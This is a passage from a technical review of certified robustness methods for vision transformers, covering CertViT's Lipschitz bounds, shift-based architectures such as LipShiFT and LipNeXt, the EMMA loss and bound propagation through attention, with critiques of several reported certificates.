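| Tiny-ImageNet | 42.4% → 36.3% | 10.8% → 13.1% | 1.6 × 10²⁸ → 13.2 | 2.3% |

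Before their Lipschitz bounds were lowered, none of the models had certified robustness on any image. Their bounds were far larger than those of ordinary convolutional networks. In the same experiments, an unconstrained convolutional network on Tiny-ImageNet had a bound of 2.9 × 10⁸, about twenty orders of magnitude below the transformer's.

The treatment reduced the models' Lipschitz bounds far more than it changed their behavior under attack. On MNIST, the bound fell by 13 orders of magnitude, while accuracy under attack rose by 0.8 points. Most of the original bound was therefore probably slack, and removing it made the model easier to certify without making it much more robust.

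Certified accuracy falls from 33.1% to 2.3% across the three colour datasets, although their bounds after treatment are similar. Under the certificate formula, a prediction needs a margin of 1.8 on CIFAR-10, 2.4 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. The harder datasets have more classes, and the models seldom score the top class that far above the second.

The CIFAR-10 transformer withstood the attack on only 42.7% of images, so even a perfect certificate couldn't cover more than that. A tighter Lipschitz bound could therefore close at most a quarter of the gap to BRONet's 70.6%.

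The treatment saves little computing time if one also has to train the model. On CIFAR-10, the treatment took 3.6 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, slightly more than the 3.3 × 10¹⁵ needed for the original training.

### Fourteen ImageNet models

Gupta and Verma then treated seven ViTs, three DeiTs (ViTs trained with a different recipe) and four Swin transformers. The letters T, S, B and L stand for tiny, small, base and large, and the number after the slash is the patch width. The margin in the table is the margin a prediction must have to be certified at a radius of 36/255. It equals the bound times √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2.

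| Model | Accuracy with L2 attention | Accuracy after treatment | Bound after treatment | Margin needed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 62.5% | 57.9% | 10.9 | 2.2 | 21.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | 73.7% | 69.2% | 72.9 | 14.6 | 0 |
| ViT-S/32 | 67.5% | 63.1% | 317.4 | 63.4 | 0 |
| ViT-B/8 | 79.9% | 75.5% | 785.1 | 157 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.8% | 73.2% | 1,720.4 | 343 | 0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 74.1% | 70.4% | 8,791.7 | 1,755 | 0 |
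| ViT-L/16 | 81.9% | 77.8% | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁸ | 0 |
| DeiT-T | 71.8% | 67.2% | 13.6 | 2.7 | 17.3% |
| DeiT-S | 70.5% | 64.6% | 93.7 | 18.7 | 0 |
| DeiT-B | 74.2% | 69.6% | 4,592.0 | 917 | 0 |
| Swin-T | 71.2% | 65.8% | 483.6 | 96.6 | 0 |
| Swin-S | 74.3% | 69.7% | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁷ | 0 |
| Swin-B | 78.5% | 73.6% | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 0 |
| Swin-L | 79.8% | 73.9% | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 0 |

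Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with softmax, so a margin of M makes the winning class exp(M) times as likely as the runner-up. ViT-T/16 needs a margin of 2.2, which is a ratio of about 9, and many predictions reach it. ViT-S/16 needs a margin of 14.6, which is a ratio of about two million. For ViT-L/16, the ratio would have more than a hundred million digits.

Even the two successes depend on a test radius that is very small for images of this size. At a radius of 1, also common for ImageNet, ViT-T/16 would need a margin of 15.4, more than ViT-S/16 needs at the smaller radius.

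Gupta and Verma attribute the zeros to a loose bound that grows with the depth and size of the network. The attack results are consistent with this. On a sample of 1,000 images, one per class, the treated ViT-L/16 kept 74.8% accuracy under attack. Since the bound doesn't rule out any lower value, the model's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to about 75%.

The treatment also made all fourteen models slightly more robust in practice. Accuracy under attack rose by 1.9 to 5.0 points compared with the L2 models, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 3.7 to 5.9 points. With 1,000 images, a gain of this size in one model could be partly due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to produce gains in all fourteen.

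### How the bounds count attention and residual branches

A bound of 10.9 is remarkably small for a network with twelve blocks. *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* (2024) gives the usual rule for one block of a vision transformer:

(1 + Lip(attention) · Lip(LayerNorm)) · (1 + Lip(MLP) · Lip(LayerNorm)).

ViT-T/16 has 24 factors of this kind. If the patch embedding and the classification head each have a constant of 1, the product is 10.9 only if the factors average about 1.105, so each branch could pass on at most about a tenth of any change in its input. But for attention layers of this size, Kim and colleagues' formula gives about 41 when all the matrices have spectral norm 1. Reducing this to 0.1 would require the query, value and output matrices to each have a spectral norm of about 0.14.

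Branches this weak would barely alter the tokens, yet the model keeps 57.9% accuracy, and the method is meant to preserve each layer's outputs. This makes it doubtful that the reported bound follows the usual rule. Gupta and Verma attribute the huge bounds of the untreated models to attention and residual branches, but the only formula they give for a whole network is the product of spectral norms along a plain chain of layers. They don't explain how they combine the branches.

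The three ViT-Base models give another reason for doubt. They have the same depth and width but different numbers of tokens: 785 for patches of 8 pixels, 197 for 16 and 50 for 32. The L2 attention bound grows with the number of tokens. If the matrices had spectral norm 1, the combined bound for the twelve attention steps would be about 10¹⁰ times larger for ViT-B/8 than for ViT-B/32. But the reported bound is smaller for ViT-B/8, at 785, than for ViT-B/32, at 8,792. This isn't conclusive because the models have different weights, but we would expect it if the calculation left out the number of tokens.

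The paper also omits LayerNorm, which can have a gain of about 1,000. *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* includes LayerNorm but bounds its gain by the largest learned scale, which holds only if each token's standard deviation is at least 1. A valid bound must allow for smaller standard deviations unless they are proved impossible.

Two smaller errors can also make the bound too low. Gupta and Verma read GELU's Lipschitz constant off a graph as 1.12, but it is 1.1289. Over twelve MLPs, this difference can make the bound up to 10% too low. They also estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them. If 48 norms in a chain were each 1% too low, their product would be 38% too low.

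If the calculation leaves out any of these factors, the true bounds are higher and the certified accuracies of 21.7% and 17.3% are not proved. These accuracies should be treated as provisional until someone recomputes them with an explicit formula.

### The convolutional results and later work

Gupta and Verma also applied the method to small convolutional networks, where the bound is much easier to calculate. They compared it with three methods that train such networks from scratch. BCP combines a global Lipschitz bound with lower and upper limits on each number in the network. GloRo adds an extra class that gets the highest score whenever a prediction can't be certified, so that training discourages such predictions. Local-Lip computes a tighter Lipschitz bound around each image. In the table of certified accuracies, 4C3F means four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and a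 dash means the paper gives no result.

| Dataset and network | BCP | GloRo | Local-Lip | *CertViT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4C3F | 44.9% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | 50.0% | 49.0% | 67.6% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 6C2F | 51.3% | 49.3% | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8C2F | – | 21.3% | 22.9% | 25.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F | – | 22.4% | 27.4% | 26.3% |

Local-Lip outperforms *CertViT* on Tiny-ImageNet in Gupta and Verma's own figures, although they write that their method is the best on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, their comparison relies on weak results for the rival methods. Menon and colleagues list GloRo at 60.0% and Local-Lip at 60.7% for the 6C2F network, both higher than the 57.3% of *CertViT*.

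The 69.1% for the 4C3F network is extraordinary for a model with 2.5 million parameters. In the comparison by Menon and colleagues, the best other 4C3F network has 59.2%. LiResNet, a certified residual network, needs 49 million parameters and additional computer-generated training images to reach 70.0%. Nobody seems to have reproduced the 69.1%. Menon and colleagues repeat the transformer results from *CertViT* but not the convolutional ones, and they remark that the method doesn't seem to scale to more complex datasets. (They also list the small transformers at ten times their actual size, which makes them look comparable to much larger models.)

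In an undated student project, *Robust Vision Transformers via Lipschitz Certification and Attention Regularization*, Setia and Jayanandan combined *CertViT* with JaSMin, the softmax penalty of Yudin and colleagues. This appears to be the only reimplementation of *CertViT*. They report a 21% gain in accuracy under attack on MNIST but no certified accuracy. They also found that JaSMin could make the model more robust even when the model's global Lipschitz bound got looser.

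No later method seems to convert a pretrained vision transformer by lowering its global Lipschitz bound. *SpecFormer* penalizes large singular values but offers no certificates, and work on certifying existing models, such as *Certifying Adapters* (2024), uses random noise instead. According to *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, one reason is that known bounds for attention don't give a simple, enforceable limit on how much a change in the pixels can affect the layers that follow. Its method therefore adds noise right after the patch embedding, where such a limit is easy to enforce.

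The difficulty also arises without pretrained weights. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which introduced LiResNet, also tested transformers built only from Lipschitz-continuous parts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. None of the variants beat a LiResNet of the same configuration. The paper tightened the bound for the MLPs but concluded that the available Lipschitz replacements for attention were still too loose.

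## Replacing attention with fixed shifts

If the bounds for attention are too loose, a designer can replace attention with a fixed rule. Vision transformers need some way to move information between tokens, but it doesn't have to use weights computed from the image. One very simple rule shifts some of each token's feature values to neighbouring tokens. This shift has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for any number of tokens, whereas the L2 attention layer of ViT-Base's size had a bound of 82.

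### Shifting channels between neighbouring tokens

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *When Shift Operation Meets Vision Transformer*, built ShiftViT to test whether vision transformers need attention at all. ShiftViT keeps the layout of Swin, the transformer that computes attention within small windows, but replaces each attention layer with a shift. In each block, one twelfth of the channels (the entries of each token) move one position to the left, and equal shares move right, up and down. The other two thirds stay in place. The MLP that follows combines each token's remaining values with those shifted in from its neighbours. The shift has no weights and needs no arithmetic.

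Suppose a row has three tokens with two channels each, (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and the first channel moves one position to the right. ShiftViT fills the gap with a zero, which gives (0, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 6) and loses the 5. A circular shift moves the 5 into the gap, which gives (5, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 6). The circular shift only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the ℓ2 length of any perturbation. ShiftViT's zero-filled shift can shorten a perturbation but can't lengthen it.

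The table gives accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images.

| Size | Swin | ShiftViT, attention replaced by shifts | ShiftViT, enlarged to Swin's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 81.3% | 79.4% | 81.7% |
| Small | 83.0% | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| Base | 83.5% | 82.3% | 83.3% |

Replacing attention with shifts removes about a third of the parameters and lowers accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues then used the saved parameters to add blocks, which recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

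Removing the shift lowered the tiny model's accuracy from 81.7% to 72.9%. The model without the shift can still combine some neighbouring patches, because ShiftViT merges groups of 2 × 2 patches between its four stages. Switching from training settings typical of convolutional networks to those typical of transformers also raised accuracy from 76.4% to 81.7%, mostly through longer training.

These results show that a vision model can reach about 83% on ImageNet without attention. But Wang and colleagues trained their classifiers on ImageNet alone, so the results don't show whether shifts would benefit as much as attention does from pretraining on hundreds of millions of images.

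### The EMMA loss

Two certified models, LipShiFT and LipNeXt, replace attention with fixed shifts. Both train with the EMMA loss (Efficient Margin Maximization), which *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* introduced along with the convolutional LiResNet. The earlier GloRo loss pushes away only the class competing most closely with the predicted one, and when there are many classes, the closest competing class keeps changing. Early in training on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. As a result, one pass can undo the progress made in the previous pass.

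EMMA handles all rivals at once. Let f_y be the score of the correct class and fᵢ the score of class i. Let Kᵢ be a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two scores. The radius currently certified against class i is

κᵢ = (f_y − fᵢ) / Kᵢ.

EMMA restricts κᵢ to the range from 0 to the target radius ε, calls the result ε̃ᵢ, and computes

loss = −log [ exp(f_y) / Σ exp(fᵢ + ε̃ᵢ · Kᵢ) ].

The sum runs over all classes, and ε̃ᵢ is 0 for the correct class. This is cross-entropy loss with each incorrect class's score raised by the most it could gain on the correct class's score within the radius ε̃ᵢ.

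Suppose ε is 36/255 (about 0.141), every Kᵢ is 10, and the correct class has a score of 3. EMMA treats three rivals with scores of 4, 2 and 0 differently:

- *Score 4.* The rival is ahead, so ε̃ᵢ is 0 and its score stays at 4. Training first has to get the classification right.
- *Score 2.* The certified radius is 0.1, short of the target. EMMA raises the score by 0.1 × 10 to 3, level with the correct class, so training pushes the two apart.
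- *Score 0.* The certified radius of 0.3 exceeds the target. EMMA raises the score by only 1.41, and the rival has little effect on the loss.

Training treats ε̃ᵢ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the raised score in the second case would equal f_y by definition, and the rival's own score would cancel out. Kᵢ still receives a gradient, so training can also lower the loss by lowering the Lipschitz bound.

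Replacing an earlier GloRo loss with EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10. This fits the explanation that the changing rivals are a problem mainly when there are many classes.

### From ShiftViT to LipShiFT

Menon and colleagues presented LipShiFT at an ICLR workshop on AI verification in 2025. The shift operation in ShiftViT already had a Lipschitz constant of 1, so they changed the parts around it.

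| Part of ShiftViT | Replacement in LipShiFT | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GroupNorm, a relative of LayerNorm | CenterNorm | Avoids dividing by a standard deviation near zero |
| GELU | MaxMin | Lowers the constant from 1.13 to 1 |
| MLP | Linear residual convolution | Gives a tighter bound for the residual addition |
| Adaptive average pooling | Average pooling with a fixed window | Makes the constant easy to compute |
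| Linear classification head | Head with normalized weights | Helps certification when there are many classes |
| Standard initial weights | Weights with spectral norm 1 | Keeps the bound small at the start of training |

The linear residual convolution comes from LiResNet and avoids the slack in the usual Lipschitz bound for a residual addition, which is 1 plus the branch's Lipschitz constant. If the branch is a single linear map W, the sum is also linear, with matrix I + W, so a program can estimate its spectral norm directly. For example, if W is −0.5 times the identity, the usual bound is 1.5, but the true constant is 0.5. This design requires removing the activation function from inside each branch and applying a nonlinearity after the addition.

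Menon and colleagues describe their initial weights as orthogonal, but their formula divides a random matrix by its largest singular value. This gives the matrix a spectral norm of 1 without making it orthogonal. Training can then raise the norm, because LipShiFT relies on the EMMA loss to discourage large bounds and sets no strict limit.

The models in the next table have 49 million parameters. The attack and the certificates are both tested at a radius of 36/255, and the last column gives the margin that the listed Lipschitz bound requires at that radius. "Generated" means that training also used 5 million images from a diffusion model.

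| Training data | Accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Reported certified accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 192.0 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 73.6% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 427.2 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 34.1% | 47.7 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, generated | 44.5% | 37.8% | 35.8% | 68.6 | 13.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36.2% | 32.1% | 28.1% | 26.7 | 5.3 |

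A bound of 427 would be far too large for most networks in this field. After *CertViT* treated a ViT-S/16, the network had a bound of 72.9 and certified nothing. LipShiFT's margins are much larger because EMMA makes them grow with the bound. The size of the bound alone is therefore a poor guide to robustness.

Menon and colleagues also trained four sizes of LipShiFT, from 21 to 195 million parameters, and certified accuracy rose with size. The two smaller models converged after about 500 passes through the data, but the two larger ones had not converged after 800, so their results may understate the benefit of size. Batch size mattered more than the learning rate or the dropout rate, and the smallest batch they tried, 128 images, worked best.

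Menon and colleagues overstate the sizes of the small *CertViT* transformers tenfold, which distorts the comparison with LipShiFT. The transformers have 4.09, 4.92 and 9.06 million parameters. LipShiFT is more than five times as large as *CertViT* on Tiny-ImageNet and twelve times as large on CIFAR-10, although Menon and colleagues conclude that it does better on Tiny-ImageNet with a model about half as large. LipShiFT's lead in reported certified accuracy, 63.2% against 33.1% on CIFAR-10, may therefore be due to its size as well as its design.

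### Dropout and the certified radius

One step in LipShiFT's certification looks unsound. During training, dropout sets each entry in a layer to zero with probability p, and the related DropPath skips whole branches at random. Both are off at inference, but Menon and colleagues still multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by 1 − p when they compute certificates, to compensate for the effect of dropout on training.

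But a certificate applies to the network as it runs at inference, when dropout is off. A dropout layer then passes its input on unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 for any p.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constant by 1 − p can make the certificate invalid. For example, a classifier with one input x and the two scores x and −x has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and its margin at x = 1 is 2. The certificate formula gives a radius of 2 / (√2 · √2) = 1, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary at 0. If p is 0.5, multiplying the constant by 1 − p doubles the radius to 2, but the classifier predicts the other class at x = −0.5, which is within that radius.

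The factor would make sense for the original form of dropout, which multiplies a layer's outputs by 1 − p at inference and so makes the network less sensitive. Menon and colleagues use PyTorch, whose standard dropout scales up the surviving entries during training and changes nothing at inference. Unless their code uses a different form of dropout, the factor is unjustified.

The reported radii are then too large by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so the certified accuracy reported at 36/255 is valid only at (1 − p) · 36/255, assuming the rest of the bound is correct. That radius is 32.4/255 for p = 0.1 and 14.4/255 for p = 0.6. Menon and colleagues tested rates across this range but don't give the rate for their main models, so a reader can't correct the results.

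Their dropout experiment is consistent with this concern. The model with p = 0.6 had the lowest accuracy on unperturbed images but the highest certified accuracy, and they attribute this to the factor itself. Each dropout rate implies a different valid radius, so the experiment doesn't show which rate makes a model more robust.

The AutoAttack results can't settle the question. Accuracy under attack is above the reported certified accuracy in every case, so the certificates could all be true even though the calculation doesn't prove them. But the two figures are unusually close, 1.3 to 1.8 points apart on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.2 points for the strongest LiResNet in the same comparison. Either a tight bound or inflated certificates would produce a small gap. Recomputing the certificates without the factor would resolve this without any retraining.

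### When a convolution preserves length

Hu and colleagues had a more principled reason for using shifts in LipNeXt (ICLR 2026). They wanted every layer to preserve length exactly. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. Hu and colleagues proved that a depthwise convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the channel by a fixed amount and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign.

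To see why, consider two images that each have one bright pixel, in different places. The images are orthogonal as vectors, and a linear map that preserves all lengths would keep them orthogonal. The convolution turns each image into a copy of the kernel at the pixel's position. If the kernel has several nonzero entries, the pixels can be placed so that both copies are nonzero at exactly one shared position. The inner product of the copies is then the product of the two entries there, which isn't zero, so the convolution doesn't preserve all lengths. With the kernel (0.6, 0.8), for example, neighbouring pixels give an inner product of 0.48.

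This argument requires the kernel to be no wider than about half the image, so that the copies don't also overlap around the edges. Hu and colleagues state the theorem without this condition, which makes it false for very small images. On a 3 × 3 image, a kernel with the row (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and zeros elsewhere also preserves length. They miss this case because they assume in their proof, without justification, that all nonzero entries are equal. The gap doesn't affect LipNeXt, since a circular shift always preserves length.

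The theorem also doesn't cover convolutions that mix channels, which can preserve length without being shifts. Convolutional networks such as BRONet use these.

### The LipNeXt block

Let X be the set of tokens and S a circular shift that moves some channels by one position in each of the four directions. One block computes

Y = Rᵀ S(R(X + p))

Z = σ(M Y + b)

and hands Z to the next block. R and M are learned orthogonal matrices that act on each token's channels, p and b are learned offsets, and σ is the activation function.

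The offset p adds one number to all the channels at each position, which gives the network information about where a token is. R then rotates the channels, S shifts some of them to neighbouring tokens, and Rᵀ rotates them back. Because the shift comes between the two rotations, they don't cancel, and R determines which combinations of channels move. Each block can therefore move different information. M then mixes the channels within each token.

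The offset, the rotations and the shift all preserve the distance between two inputs. If σ also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does the block, and so does a stack of any number of blocks. LipNeXt has no normalization layers or residual additions that could inflate the bound.

The activation function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = 0.5 and suitable rotations before and after, it is equivalent to MaxMin. For the pair (−5, 3), a rotation gives the scaled difference −8/√2 and the scaled sum −2/√2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives (3, −5), the same pair in descending order. Changing β adjusts how nonlinear the network is, and LipNeXt uses β = 0.75.

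Before the classification head, LipNeXt combines all positions by L2 pooling, which takes the square root of the sum of each channel's squared values and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Average pooling over n positions has a smaller constant, 1/√n, but it shrinks local features by an even larger factor. If a channel has the value v at one of 64 positions and zero elsewhere, the average is v/64, and dividing by the constant of 1/8 gives v/8. L2 pooling gives v, so it retains eight times as much signal relative to its constant.

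### Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training

An ordinary training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from each matrix, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. Most earlier methods therefore train unconstrained parameters and convert them into an orthogonal matrix whenever the network runs, which is slow. Hu and colleagues instead update the orthogonal matrix directly, using a step that keeps it orthogonal. This approach is called manifold optimization because the set of orthogonal matrices is a manifold.

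In two dimensions, a rotation matrix can stay a rotation matrix only by turning through some further angle. More generally, the update replaces X with

X · exp(A),

where A comes from the gradient and is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so the product is orthogonal too. The pseudocode in the paper omits the step that makes A skew-symmetric, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the formula in the text.

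The matrix exponential is an infinite sum, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 and so on, and computing it accurately takes a lot of computation. But large models train with small steps, so A is small and a few terms are enough. LipNeXt stops after A²/2 if the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. It adds one more term for norms up to 0.25 and another for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential only for larger updates.

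Stopping after A²/2 can stretch a vector slightly, by a factor of up to about 1 + θ⁴/8, where θ is the largest angle by which the update turns any vector. At a Frobenius norm of 0.05, the stretch is at most about two parts in ten million. Thousands of such errors can add up, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

Hu and colleagues also adapted Lookahead, a technique that steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to where they were some steps earlier. Plain averaging doesn't work for LipNeXt's orthogonal matrices, because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, the average of a rotation by 0° and one by 180° is the zero matrix. Hu and colleagues instead return to the earlier matrix and apply half of the rotation accumulated since then.

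The design trains quickly. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. LipNeXt can use bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits. But LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format, and BRONet's complex arithmetic can't take full advantage of it.

Brau and colleagues caution that with reduced precision, whether the Lipschitz constant stays at 1 depends on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline. If rounding let each of 64 matrices stretch vectors by 0.1%, the network's constant would be 1.066, and the certified radii would be about 7% too large. A strict certificate therefore needs both accurately recomputed norms and an allowance for rounding when the network runs.

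### What each part of LipNeXt contributes

The full model in the next table has 32 blocks, a width of 2,048 channels and 256 million parameters. Hu and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and tested each version on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, a quarter of the channels shifted | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| No shift | 62.2% | 53.6% |
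| All channels shifted | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| No position offset | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| Zeros at the edges instead of circular shifts | 84.6% | 72.6% |
| Zeros at the edges and no position offset | 84.5% | 72.4% |
| MaxMin instead of β-Abs | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| Absolute value of all channels (β = 1) | 84.3% | 72.5% |
| No regular return to orthogonal matrices | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| No Lookahead | 84.4% | 72.4% |

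The shift matters far more than any other part. The remaining changes each lower the score by about one point or less, and some of these differences could be due to chance because the paper gives a single figure for each.

Shifting all the channels also hurts performance. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model then loses information about where features were. Another possible reason is that some information never mixes. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard and every channel moves by exactly one position, information on black squares always moves to white squares and vice versa. On a grid with an even number of rows and columns, information that starts on different colours therefore stays separate until the final pooling. Leaving some channels in place avoids this.

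In the edge results, filling with zeros helps a model with no other information about position because the zeros mark where the image ends. Once the offset p provides that information, the circular shift does better because it preserves length.

### Scaling up

Hu and colleagues studied the effect of model size on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The first table gives results for a 32-block model at different widths.

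| Width | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each row has about twice as many parameters as the one before, and each doubling adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy. The gains show no sign of slowing up to a billion parameters.

The second table varies the number of blocks at a width of 2,048.

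| Blocks | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Here the gains shrink with each doubling of depth and stop near 64 blocks. However, the result for 128 blocks is uncertain, because the paper lists the same model, with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048, at 28.9% instead of 26.8% in a third comparison, of different shapes with a billion parameters each. If the higher figure is right, depth still helps beyond 64 blocks. If both are right and the runs differ only by chance or in their training settings, many of the smaller differences in these tables mean little. The best shape in the third comparison, 32 blocks with a width of 4,096, reached 30.0%, and the worst, with 8 blocks, reached 28.6%.

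On all 1,000 classes, the largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, has 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A separate model of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. Doubling the parameters from one to two billion raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at the smaller radius and 1.3 points at the larger one.

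Increasing model size helps less when data are scarce. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting. With additional generated images, a model with 512 million parameters reached 81.7% and 55.8% at these two radii.

### Whether a model without attention is a transformer

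Menon and colleagues have some grounds for calling LipShiFT a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches and alternates between mixing tokens and processing each token separately, as transformers do. ShiftViT's results also suggest that this layout and the training recipe account for much of a vision transformer's accuracy. But Wang and colleagues note that their model, ShiftViT, could equally be classified as a pure MLP architecture.

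LipNeXt is further from a transformer, since it also lacks residual additions and normalization. Each of its blocks performs a convolution in the mathematical sense, with a plus-shaped kernel that mixes channels. Rᵀ S R replaces every token with a fixed linear combination of itself and its four neighbours, using the same matrices at every position. Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt as convolution-free because it stores no kernels, while Brau and colleagues describe it as emulating a convolution. Brau and colleagues evidently don't count it as a transformer, since they know of no transformer with certificates as strong as those of convolutional models.

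In both shift models the mixing weights don't depend on the image, so the models avoid the problem of bounding attention. This is no disadvantage when training a certified image classifier from scratch, but it doesn't help certify an existing vision transformer, because a fixed shift can't reproduce what a trained attention layer computes.

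## Propagating bounds through attention

Bound propagation can certify a trained transformer without replacing its attention layers. The verifier computes bounds on the activations layer by layer and certifies an image if the lower bound on the margin is positive. Tokens are bounded for inputs near a given image, so the method works even though dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound. But the verifier has to repeat the calculation for every image, and the bounds get looser with each layer.

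### Why attention is harder than ReLU

ReLU takes one number and is linear on either side of zero. If the bounds show that the input is always positive or always negative, ReLU adds no error. Otherwise, the verifier can treat the positive and negative cases separately, since ReLU is exactly linear in each.

Attention multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. Splitting the factors' ranges doesn't make these products linear. The error of a linear bound on a product is proportional to the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving one range only halves the error. One ViT-Base block also computes about 60 million of these products per image, compared with about 600,000 GELU activations.

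Softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the scores for its query, and each output token depends on every input token. Loose bounds on one token therefore loosen the bounds on all the tokens in the next block.

### What intervals lose

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number. Suppose all the values in an attention layer equal 1 and every score lies between −1 and 1. The output is a weighted average of ones, so it is exactly 1 whatever the scores are.

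Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds each attention weight separately. With two tokens whose scores lie between −1 and 1, a weight is smallest when its own score is −1 and the other is 1, which gives 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. It is largest when the scores are reversed, which gives about 0.88. If both tokens have a value of 1, adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits bounds the output between 0.24 and 1.76.

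With 65 tokens (8 × 8 patches and a class token), each weight lies between 0.0021 and 0.104, and IBP bounds the output between about 0.14 and 6.7. Reaching the upper bound would require all 65 weights to be at their maximum together, which is impossible because they sum to 1. The next layer still starts from this range, although the true output is constant.

### Linear bounds for products

Linear relaxation encloses each operation between two linear functions of its inputs, which preserves some of the dependence that intervals discard. If x lies between a and b, and y between c and d, then

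xy ≤ d·x + a·y − a·d

xy ≥ c·x + a·y − a·c.

The first inequality holds because (x − a)(d − y) can't be negative, and the second because (x − a)(y − c) can't be.

Suppose a query entry q lies between 1.5 and 2.5, a key entry k lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and a later layer computes qk − 3q. Interval arithmetic gives 3.75 to 8.75 for the product and 4.5 to 7.5 for 3q, so it bounds the difference between −3.75 and 4.25. The linear upper bound on the product is 3.5q + 1.5k − 5.25. Subtracting 3q leaves 0.5q + 1.5k − 5.25, which is at most 1.25. The linear lower bound similarly gives −1.25. Both limits are exact here because the linear functions keep q as a variable, so most of it cancels when 3q is subtracted.

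A linear bound propagation program such as CROWN, the method underlying the verifier α,β-CROWN, works backwards from the margin. It replaces the output of the last layer with a linear bound in terms of that layer's input, then does the same for the layer before, until it reaches the pixels. The result is an inequality of the form

margin ≥ A·x + c.

Within ℓ∞ distance ε of an image x₀, the right-hand side is at least A·x₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A.

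*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020) extended this approach to language transformers with a method called CrownBaF, which uses the two product bounds above. For softmax, CrownBaF bounds each exponential from above by a straight line between the ends of its range and from below by a tangent, and it bounds the division similarly.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) ran CrownBaF on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. On film reviews, it averaged 0.06 seconds with one layer and 11 seconds with six layers of width 512. These models leave out the division in LayerNorm. The test perturbs only one word's vector, so most products in the first layer have at least one fixed factor. An attack on an image can change every patch, so both factors are uncertain in almost every product.

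### Tighter bounds for softmax

DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues introduced in 2021, represents uncertain numbers with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each number as a fixed centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns, which different numbers can share. When the network subtracts one number from another, the contributions of a shared unknown can cancel. Unlike CrownBaF, DeepT also constrains the attention weights to sum to 1. In the example with equal values, this constraint alone gives the exact output.

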